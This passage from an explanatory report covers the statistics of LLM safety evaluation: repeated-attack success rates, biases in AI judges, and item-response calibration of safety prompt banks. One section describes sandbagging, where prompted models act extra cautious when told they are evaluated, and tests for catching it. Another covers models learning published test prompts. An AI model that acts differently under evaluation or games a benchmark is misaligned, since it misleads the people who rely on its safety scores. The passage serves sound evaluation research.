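This also explains the rerun of Generation Exploitation. More random settings barely changed the average chance of success, but they raised the chance for many requests from practically zero to small, and small chances add up over 49 tries.

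The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries for the same reason. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. The attack that did worse on the first try had overtaken the other by the 15th. Readers can't see such reversals when a company reports a *k*-attempt rate for only one value of *k*.

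Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the mix of easy and hard goals shapes the whole curve. On any one goal, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. The average over goals shrinks much more slowly. Suppose the goals' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing *k* times is then

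∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

so 10% of goals survive nine tries and 1% survive 99. If every goal had *p* = 0.5, only 0.2% would survive nine tries. The easy goals fall early, and the ones that remain are mostly hard.

In earlier data from repeated attacks on leading models, covering 159 harmful requests, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power law, *ak*^(−*b*), where *k* is the number of attempts. When the success rate is high, this logarithm is close to the failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears only if the density of requests whose chance of success per attempt is *p* behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1) near *p* = 0. A small *b* means that many requests are nearly impossible and the attacker progresses slowly. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded against it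 within the budget. It had no such tail of hard requests, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

If evaluators know the mix of goals, they can predict success at budgets they cannot afford to test. Feng and colleagues make *n* tries per goal, fit a Beta distribution to the goals' success probabilities, and use its parameter *α* to extrapolate to *N* tries:

success at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

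For example, a 60% success rate after 100 tries and *α* = 0.3 would give 80% after 1,000 tries. In their tests, predictions of the success rate after 1,000 tries, based on only 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

But no single Beta distribution fits the results in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), where some goals succeeded on nearly every try, others succeeded rarely, and many never succeeded in 100 tries. If some goals are truly impossible, the success rate has a ceiling that the formula above leaves out. A hundred tries are too few to show whether a goal is impossible, because all 100 tries would still fail about 90% of the time for a goal with a 0.1% chance of success per try.

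All these calculations also assume that the chance of success is the same on every try, whereas an adaptive attacker learns from failure. Suppose its chance per try is 1% for the first ten tries and 10% for the next ten. It reaches the goal within twenty tries 68% of the time, whereas extrapolating from the first ten would give 18%. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by recording the try on which the attacker first reached each goal, which gives the success rate at every smaller budget.

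### The judge's mistakes

Two scores with the same estimand can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let *α* now be the true share of harmful responses. The judge flags some share of these, its *true positive rate* (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the harmless ones, its *false positive rate* (FPR). The expected score is the sum of the two groups:

E[score] = TPR·*α* + FPR·(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

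| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful responses | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge is quicker to call its responses harmful.

Real judges do make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

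A judge can also inflate the score of a particular method of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three models. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, came first with 96.0% under the rule that looks for refusal phrases and last with 2.7% under the AI judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack, and 31 merely translated the request back into English. The rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

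False positives matter most when the target is resistant. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 5.9% of responses, most of them harmless. Repeated tries make this worse. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, has a 98% chance of flagging at least one in 392, so if one flagged response counts as a success, a target that never produces anything harmful would score 98%.

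*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that, on the 20 hardest requests in one experiment, almost all the successes that one judge found were false. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, discounting the false positives moved an attack based on mass repetition from the highest success rate to the lowest. The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced set of these responses and found that they often did little better than chance. One judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. The judges would probably be more accurate in ordinary use, because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals that are easiest to recognise.

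### Correcting the judge, and replacing it

If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

*α* = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B, so the false gap disappears. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI judges. People label a sample of responses, and the evaluator estimates the two error rates by comparing the judge's labels with theirs.

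The number of labels limits the precision. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 200 labels for system B, split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, give a 95% interval of about ±9 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other responses. Labelling 200 random responses and ignoring the judge would give about ±7 points. A judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses reduces the uncertainty only if it is right at least 85% of the time, and it has to be right more often when the true share of harmful responses is far from one half. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough.

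To label fewer responses, an evaluator might estimate the judge's error rates on one target and reuse them for another. This is safe only if the error rates are the same for both targets, though the share of harmful responses can differ. Applying system B's error rates to system A gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%, instead of 50%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that any mismatch in error rates is divided by TPR − FPR, so a poor judge magnifies it. In a test with biology questions, sharing error rates between two models led to the confident conclusion that the more accurate one was worse. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on responses from each model before pooling anything. For attack scores, Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's accuracy reported by attack method too.

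Labels on randomly chosen responses are not enough to correct a *k*-attempt rate, because the evaluator picks the most harmful-looking response of many, and false positives are more common among responses picked this way. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise validating the whole procedure, including the selection.

The same errors can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful in each of two successive rounds. If the first judge has the error rates given for system B and its replacement has those given for system A, the reported rate falls from 60% to 46%. This can happen even when the same AI model is the judge in both rounds, if its instructions change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge used 12 versions of its instructions, and the rate of harmful responses it reported for DeepSeek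 V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation across the six models tested came from wording alone.

An evaluator who has to change judges can use saved responses to run a bridge study like the one that explained the 1986 reading scores. *Escaping Alignment* used a second judge to rescore 12 million responses from a small Qwen model, and the success rate per response fell from 4.4% to 0.3%. Rescoring does not show which judge is more accurate, so the evaluator should also run both on responses that people have labelled.

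Adaptive attacks require more than rescoring old responses with a new judge, because the judge's verdicts often influence the attacker's next attempt or determine when it stops. A new judge would therefore have led to different responses. To measure that effect, the evaluator would have to rerun the whole attack on an unchanged model, once with each judge.

### Red teaming as proof of existence

Much red teaming doesn't need any of this, because its purpose is to find failures rather than count them. One reproducible harmful response proves that the model can produce it, whatever the counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that not all red teaming can or should produce measurements, and that examples of unexpected failures are valuable without numbers. They criticize people who turn such findings into success rates and then use those rates to rank models or attacks.

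When a red team finds a failure in a model, it proves only that the failure exists. Finding one failure in each of two models does not show which is safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that finding no risks does not show that risks are low, especially when the red team had little access or few resources.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticisms of success rates but argues that test results can still be informative, and calculates how informative they are. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful response is 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the test provides almost no evidence about rare harms.

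A single harmful response in the 520 would show that the model can fail, but it would also favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate predicts about five harmful responses.

Kaur applies the same calculation to adaptive attackers. If an attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An attack with a high success rate is informative only if it succeeds much less often against safer models.

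## A calibrated bank of fixed safety prompts

Evaluators can calibrate safety prompts in the same way as exam questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for 5,255 prompts from eight published safety benchmarks, with 192 AI models as the test-takers. They believe it is the largest study of its kind. It shows how well the exam method works on AI models when the prompts are fixed, but it does not measure how models hold up against an attacker who adapts.

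### From answers to a scale

Five of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and a model passes by refusing them. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. TruthfulQA checks whether answers are true, and Health-ORSC tests judgement about harm on health topics. Each model answered each prompt once, and each benchmark's own judge marked the answers as pass or fail. The researchers then dropped the prompts on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067.

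They fitted the response model already used here for attacks and exam questions, separately for each benchmark. The software first looks for the difficulty *b* and sharpness *a* of each prompt that best explain the recorded answers, assuming that the models' abilities follow a bell curve. It then keeps those values fixed and estimates each model's ability *θ* by solving

Σ *a*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − Pⱼ(*θ*)) = *θ*

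Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if the model passed prompt *j* and 0 if it failed, and Pⱼ(*θ*) is the probability of passing at ability *θ*. The sum covers only the prompts the model answered. A model that faced harder prompts needs fewer passes to reach the same *θ*, so abilities stay on one scale even when models answer different prompts, as in adaptive exams.

Sharp prompts count for more because each term is multiplied by *a*. Suppose two models answer the same two prompts, which both have difficulty 0, but the first has *a* = 2 and the second has *a* = 0.5. The model that passes only the first prompt gets *θ* = 0.37, and the model that passes only the second gets *θ* = −0.37, although each passed half the prompts. *Position* (2025) warns that such differences are easy to misread if evaluators do not explain what they mean by ability.

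The *θ* on the right-hand side comes from the bell-curve assumption. It pulls every estimate towards the average, zero, and more strongly when the test is short. If all prompts have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model that passes 8 out of 10 gets an estimate of 0.90, and a model that passes 80 out of 100 gets 1.31. An evaluator who compared a short test this year with a long test last year could therefore see a change in a model that had stayed the same.

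Calibrating on 192 models is also risky because the sample is small; human exams often have thousands of candidates. If a prompt splits the models perfectly, so that every model above some ability passes and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving however large *a* gets. An adaptive test would then favour these prompts, because information rises with the square of *a*. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore *regularised* the fit by adding assumptions (priors) that make extreme values improbable. To test this, they split the models into two halves, calibrated the prompts on each half and checked whether the 25 sharpest prompts in one half were still sharp in the other. Without the priors, these prompts kept 28% of their sharpness on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two of the benchmarks of harmful requests. With the priors, they kept 68% and 76%, so roughly a quarter to a third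 of their apparent sharpness was still luck.

### More than one kind of safety

The separate fits gave every model eight abilities, one per benchmark. The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt, looking for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

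The first trait, *refusal strictness*, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, which all reward refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. The second trait, *truthfulness*, covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to strictness. The third, *contextual harm*, covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC and correlates at 0.65 with strictness.

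The evidence is weaker for a third trait than for a second. When the researchers fitted all the prompts at once, two traits did best on one standard criterion, and adding a third improved predictions for unseen models less than half as much as adding the second had. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The traits' labels are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it was grouped under truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose judge looks for set phrases, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect their shared scoring method.

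Averaging the benchmarks can therefore hide real differences. If a model refuses more requests of every kind, its HarmBench score rises and its OR-Bench-Hard score falls, so its average may barely change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking with 25 adaptively chosen prompts. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that stricter models scored higher on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average measures strictness, and few people would call a model safer for refusing harmless requests.

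If an adaptive test draws on a bank that mixes traits but treats every prompt as measuring the same one, it could give one model mostly harmful requests and another mostly harmless ones. The two could then get the same *θ* for different reasons. Keeping the traits apart also makes short tests more accurate. A 25-prompt test of truthfulness reproduced the TruthfulQA ranking with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for 25 prompts spread over all eight benchmarks.

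### How short the test can be

To find out how many prompts an evaluator needs, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the bank on three quarters of the models and tested the remaining quarter, over 20 random splits. With ten adaptively chosen prompts, they estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than with ten random prompts, and the resulting model rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage shrank to 4–21% at 25 prompts, and at 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. When scores were averaged over all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard's scores reversed, 25 adaptive prompts were as accurate as about 55 random ones, and beyond 100 prompts the two methods were about equal.

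The researchers estimate that a ten-prompt test saves 97–99% of the cost of running these benchmarks in full. Ten random prompts would save just as much, so the benefit of calibration is lower error. An evaluator who can run 50 or 100 prompts per benchmark gains little from choosing them adaptively.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached broadly similar results with older data and fewer models. They used recorded answers to four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and ran two more benchmarks on 29 models for about $100. In each trial they set aside ten models, calibrated the prompts on the others, and measured how many prompts they needed to rank the ten almost as the full benchmark did, meaning a rank correlation of at least 0.90.

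| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed for 0.90 | Correlation with as many random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached at 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection helped on the first four benchmarks. On HarmBench it was no better than random selection, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an advantage there at ten prompts. The two studies used different models and different measures of success (ranking in one, error in the score in the other), and either difference could explain the disagreement. On SafetyBench, random selection reached the threshold with about 556 prompts, but adaptive selection never did. This may be partly because only 19 models were left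 to calibrate more than 11,000 prompts, although WMDP had equally few models.

Spagliardi and colleagues also explain why random selection catches up. Some benchmarks contain only a few very sharp prompts. An adaptive test uses these first and then has only ordinary ones left, while a growing random sample picks up the sharp prompts by chance.

A rank correlation of 0.90 allows many errors in the ranking. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through all ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. Such a test can separate strong models from weak ones, but it cannot establish which of two similar models is safer.

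Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates can distinguish models better than pass rates can when most models pass nearly every prompt. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But the highest estimates depend on very few failures. A model that passes 99.9% of 1,000 prompts fails only one. If every prompt had *a* = 1, the standard error of that model's ability would be about 0.7, compared with 0.15 for a model that passes 95.7%. Ranking the safest models reliably would require harder prompts.

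### Checking whether a model has changed

Comparing models over time requires assuming that a model's name still refers to the same model, and that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the calibrated bank to check both assumptions.

Their first check is a *person-fit* statistic, which examiners use to detect cheating and careless answers. Suppose four prompts have *a* = 1 and difficulties −2, −1, 1 and 2. One model passes the two easy prompts and fails the two hard ones, and another does the reverse. Both pass two prompts, so both get *θ* = 0. At that ability, the first pattern has a probability of 41% and the second 0.1%. The statistic *l*_z takes the logarithm of this probability, subtracts its expected value for a model of that ability and divides by its standard deviation. A very low value means that the model's pattern of passes and failures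 is unlikely for its estimated ability.

The researchers tested this on *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate change of behaviour during an evaluation. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than they normally were. Some runs applied this caution to every one of 196 HarmBench prompts, some only to the kind of harm where the model was weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of 171 unmodified models.

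| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit | Typical rise in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest kind of harm | 28 of 31 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Prompts with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Every prompt | 11 of 31 | 1.69 |

Person-fit misses most of the runs in the last row because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary, safer model. The second check, which compares the result of a 40-prompt test with the same model's earlier ability, flagged 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of runs of every kind, but they would also flag at least 10% of honest models. The second check cannot help in a newly released model's first evaluation because there is no earlier ability to compare with.

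The third check, a *response fingerprint*, compares a model's answers prompt by prompt with answers collected earlier from the same model. It can separate models of equal ability. In the cohort of 134, a 40-prompt ability test could not separate 41 of the 8,911 pairs on any benchmark, but those pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 prompts. When the researchers queried 16 hosted models again with 500 prompts each, the fingerprints correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The remaining two entries differed less from each other than each did from itself on repeated runs, and were probably the same model under two names.

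A fingerprint's reliability depends on the estimate of how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. Repeated runs of the same hosted model gave different results on a median of 2.8% of prompts on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, where small differences in wording change the judge's verdict. One model's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of prompts. The researchers expected only 2.0% from resampling, so they conclude that the model's behaviour had changed. The change would look much less dramatic against the 25% that was typical of other models.

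Fingerprints could help anyone who links old and new attack results by retesting a model that is supposed to be unchanged, since the provider of a hosted model can alter it without changing its name. The checks are less well tested as a defence against deception, because all the sandbagging came from instructions in the prompt. The researchers did not try models trained to sandbag, which might be harder to catch, or models trained to evade these checks.

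### From prompts to attacks

Stanford AIMS Lab proposes extending the method to attacks. Evaluators would first write a specification that lists the kinds of attack to cover, the minimum number of each, the target difficulties and the scoring rules. Experts and AI models would then write a bank of attacks to fit it. The evaluators would calibrate the bank by running all of it on a panel of reference models, then test each new model with 30 to 50 adaptively chosen attacks. The chapter estimates that an adaptive test needs a third to a half as many attacks as a fixed test of the same precision.

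The bank would also contain harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise appear highly resistant. The negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard suggests that these requests are needed.

Under the chapter's proposal, evaluators would calibrate 20 to 50 AI-written attacks alongside matching human-written ones before using AI-written attacks. If the difficulties of the two sets have a correlation above 0.8, evaluators could use the AI-written attacks after correcting for any constant difference in difficulty. To correct the automated judge's average score, they would have people label a sample of the responses, subtract the judge's average on that sample from the human average, and add the result to the judge's average for all responses. For example, if the judge flags 10% of all responses, and people flag 6% of a random sample in which the judge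 flags 9%, the corrected rate is 10% + 6% − 9% = 7%.

The chapter demonstrates these steps on simulated models and attacks. The two prompt studies provide evidence for calibration and adaptive selection from real models, but only by replaying answers the models had already given to fixed prompts. Neither study calibrated multi-turn attacks or attacks on agents that use tools. Gray Swan's replay of old attacks produced the kind of data needed to calibrate these, but it covered only 13 models, which is very few.

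An attack also becomes static once it is in the bank, even if evaluators choose from the bank adaptively. A high *θ* therefore shows resistance only to known attacks, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well against those.

### Few models, many of them related

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied calibrations with few models and many items. They simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used AI benchmarks, and compared four ways of fitting the response model. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Of the four methods, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood, and Spagliardi and colleagues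 used variational inference.

Later work has mostly accepted the warning and looked for ways around it. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that item estimates are poor with 30 test takers, and follows their advice to simulate data like one's own before trusting a fit. Bulut's simulated leaderboards had between 27 and 54 test takers, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. These simulations assumed that all items separate strong from weak test takers equally well, which leaves much less to estimate. On real results from 166 coding agents, that simplification hardly changed the ability estimates, which correlated at 0.995 with those from the two-parameter model. An adaptive test of 25 tasks, chosen by difficulty alone, correlated at 0.98 with the full results.

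Evaluators with few models might therefore do better to estimate only each prompt's difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject this for safety prompts because the fitted sharpness varies about tenfold within each benchmark. In their own comparison, however, only two of three statistical criteria favour the two-parameter model on every benchmark. The third, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favours equal sharpness on seven of the eight.

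*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for mathematics and coding questions. Its calibration used only 12 models, and repeating it with any one model left out barely changed the estimated difficulties, with average correlations of at least 0.97. However, any two of these calibrations share at least ten models, so they would agree closely even if they all shared the same error. Splitting the models into separate halves, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, is a harder test.

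Calibrating on more models would make the item estimates more accurate, but slowly. In simulations from *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the error in the estimates fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. The paper suggests recording the probability that a model assigns to the correct option instead of only whether it answered correctly. In one simulation that started with 100 models scored only as right or wrong, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities improved the calibration slightly more than adding another 100 scored as right or wrong. This works for multiple-choice questions, but many companies do not disclose the probabilities, and a free-text reply to a harmful request has no correct option whose probability could be recorded.

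Counting models also overstates the evidence if many of them are related. Takayama and Shimizu's error estimates assume that models are independent, which they point out may be false for related ones. On one set of exam questions, they found a distinct pattern of answers among models derived from Mistral. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 36 came from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral, and many were versions or sizes of the same model. Suppose 190 models formed 19 families of ten, and answers to a prompt had a correlation of 0.5 within a family even after allowing for ability. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 190 models would provide about as much evidence as 190/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 35, independent models.

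Random splits do not reveal this problem, because a held-out model usually has close relatives among the models used for calibration. A stricter test would hold out all of one company's models. The cohort also contains small versions of GPT-5 but no full-sized one, so the difficulty estimates may be least reliable for the most capable models, which governments and companies most want to compare.

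### When models learn the bank

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have published their calibration and short tests, so developers can see which prompts matter most and could train a model on them, deliberately or not. Short tests are especially vulnerable to this. On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test needed six prompts per model, so learning a few dozen of the most informative prompts might be enough to raise a model's score without making it any safer. Evaluators would face the same problem as the GRE's examiners, except that the questions are already public, so nobody would have to memorise them.

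Person-fit might detect a model that had learned only some of the hard prompts, because it would still fail easier ones. If a model had learned the whole bank, its answers would look like those of a safer model, as the uniformly cautious model's did. The researchers have not tested the checks on leaked prompts. Evaluators could check for leaks more directly by keeping some prompts private, calibrating them together with the public ones, and comparing a model's ability on the two sets.

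Prompts also lose value when models improve enough to pass them. For capability tests, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) addresses this by fitting one response model to the answers of older and newer models together. It then fixes the item parameters and estimates ability using only the items that the best models of the previous half-year had not mastered. This puts successive generations on one scale, provided that enough items remain and that they have not become easier for reasons other than improved ability.

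A bank that keeps receiving new prompts needs new calibrations. In a post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say that future models will need their own calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise warn that difficulty and sharpness are relative to the models tested, not fixed properties of the prompts. Each calibration would also have its own zero, so evaluators would have to include some of the same models in both calibrations to compare scores across them. Open models are well suited to this because anyone can keep an exact copy and run it again years later.

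## Tests that write new questions for each model

A calibrated bank contains only attacks already tried on other models. An adaptive attacker writes new ones during the test, and nobody knows in advance how hard they are to withstand. In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the scoring of an adaptive exam but replace the bank with a language model that writes the questions, a method they call Generative Evolving Testing (GETA). Its questions are mostly ordinary prompts that may bring out social bias, poor moral judgement or toxic language, but like new attacks, they must be scored without knowing their difficulty in advance.

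### Training the question writer

GETA's designers started with 15,000 published test items and the answers of eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral Medium, Mistral 7B, Orca 2 13B and two sizes of Llama 2. They used these to train three neural networks together. One estimates an item's difficulty and sharpness from the eight models' passes and failures. Another estimates a model's ability from its record of answers. The item generator, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, receives a difficulty and a sharpness and writes an item to match. Training maximises, roughly,

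log P(answers | abilities, item parameters) + log P(item text | item parameters)

minus penalties that keep the abilities and item parameters close to a bell curve around zero. The first term is the usual response model. The second rewards the generator for reproducing an item's text when given that item's estimated difficulty and sharpness, so it learns what easy and hard items look like.

Each model starts the test by answering the same 50 medium-difficulty items, which give an initial estimate of its ability. Then, in each of ten rounds, GETA generates 100 new items for each model, aiming for a difficulty equal to the model's current estimated ability. All eight models answer every item four times, and GETA re-estimates the item's difficulty from the results. Only the ten items closest to the target difficulty count towards the score of the model they were written for. Items that miss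 the target by more than 0.5 become training data for the generator, so it can learn to write harder items than any in the original set. In one run on social bias, for example, Mistral Medium had an estimated ability of 0.76 and passed an item written for it that turned out to have a difficulty of 1.21. After that round, its estimate rose to 0.94.

The generator matches the requested difficulty fairly well. Jiang and colleagues had it write 500 social bias items at 25 difficulty levels and gave them to two of the models. Requested and measured difficulty correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. When they gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or the untrained Llama 3 8B ten examples and asked for items of a given difficulty, the correlations were between −0.44 and 0.11. Even a capable model evidently cannot predict the difficulty of its own questions without training on results.

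GETA scores each model on only about 150 items, but the full procedure generates 8,000 new items (100 per model in each of ten rounds, for eight models) and collects 256,000 responses to them from the eight models. Most of this work goes into finding out how difficult the new items are.

### Agreement with other measures

The researchers checked the scores by correlating them with public leaderboards for model safety, results on new items from GETA's own generator, and results on three datasets in other formats. The table shows the correlations and 90% confidence intervals.

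| | Leaderboards | Fresh GETA items | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.89 (0.26 to 0.99) | 0.93 (0.74 to 0.98) | 0.67 (0.08 to 0.91) |
| Ethics | 0.85 (0.11 to 0.98) | 0.83 (0.44 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.03 to 0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.58 (−0.46 to 0.95) | 0.90 (0.63 to 0.98) | 0.44 (−0.26 to 0.83) |

The main text of the paper rescales these figures so that 0.5 means no correlation, which turns the 0.58 for toxicity into 0.79. The intervals are wide because there are few models, and the leaderboard intervals are as wide as the standard formula gives for only five models. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks because the same generator wrote both the test and the check, although other models then paraphrased the check items.

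The evidence that writing new items improved the scores is mixed. When the researchers kept GETA's estimation method but drew items from the fixed pool, the average of the three correlations fell from 0.83 to 0.64 for social bias but rose from 0.78 to 0.82 for ethics and from 0.64 to 0.69 for toxicity. New items still protect against leaks, a benefit these correlations do not measure.

Changing the generator can also change the scores. In a smaller test with three models, the researchers replaced the Llama-based generator with one based on Phi-3 Mini. The ranking stayed the same, and they found no significant difference in relative scores. But Phi-3 Mini's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo shrank from 1.49 units to 0.01. An evaluator who upgraded the generator between two rounds could mistake such a shift for a change in the models.

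*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is a public platform built on the same approach, covering 33 models. Its generator searches for items that bring out the largest differences between the models' values, and it writes new items whenever a model is added or updated. This prevents the models from all getting the same score. But it also makes the gaps between models larger than they would be on typical questions, and older models have to answer the new items before anyone can compare them with a new model.

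### When no two targets share an item

GETA can compare its eight models because they all answer the same new items. In most adaptive attacks, the attempts written for one target are not used on others. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that average attack success rates are then unreliable for comparing models, because they depend on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions.

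Suppose target A resists 70% of the attempts written for it, and target B resists 40% of a different set. If *a* = 1 and all attempts on a given target are equally hard, each row of this table predicts exactly those results.

| Difficulty of attacks on A | Difficulty of attacks on B | Resistance of A | Resistance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.59 |

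A is more resistant in the first row, the two are equal in the second, and B is more resistant in the third. Adding 2 to B's resistance and to the difficulty of every attack on B turns the first row into the third. This leaves every difference *θ* − *b* the same, so no predicted answer changes.

Adding one constant to every resistance and every difficulty only moves the scale's arbitrary zero. But when no two targets share an item, each target can have its own constant:

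*θ*ⱼ → *θ*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ and *b* → *b* + *c*ⱼ for every attack on target *j*

The data fit equally well whatever the constants are, so we can't tell from them whether B is weak or its attacker was strong. Statisticians say that the difference in resistance is not *identified*. A million more attempts would only make the 70% and 40% estimates more precise.

Software may still produce an estimate because it uses an assumption in place of the missing information. It attributes the whole difference to the targets if it assumes that attacks on A and B are equally hard on average, or to the attacks if it assumes that the targets are equally resistant.

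### What restores the link

The simplest remedy is to start every test with the same prompts, as GETA does. If 50 shared prompts all have *a* = 1 and a difficulty equal to the target's resistance, the standard error is 0.28 for that target's resistance and 0.40 for the gap between two such targets. Later attempts made on only one target cannot reduce these errors unless there is other information about their difficulty. Shared prompts that are too easy are much less useful, and the standard error rises to 0.67 for a target whose resistance is three units above their difficulty. In GETA, scores agreed with outside measures just as well with 10 shared starting prompts as with 50, presumably because the models shared all the later prompts too.

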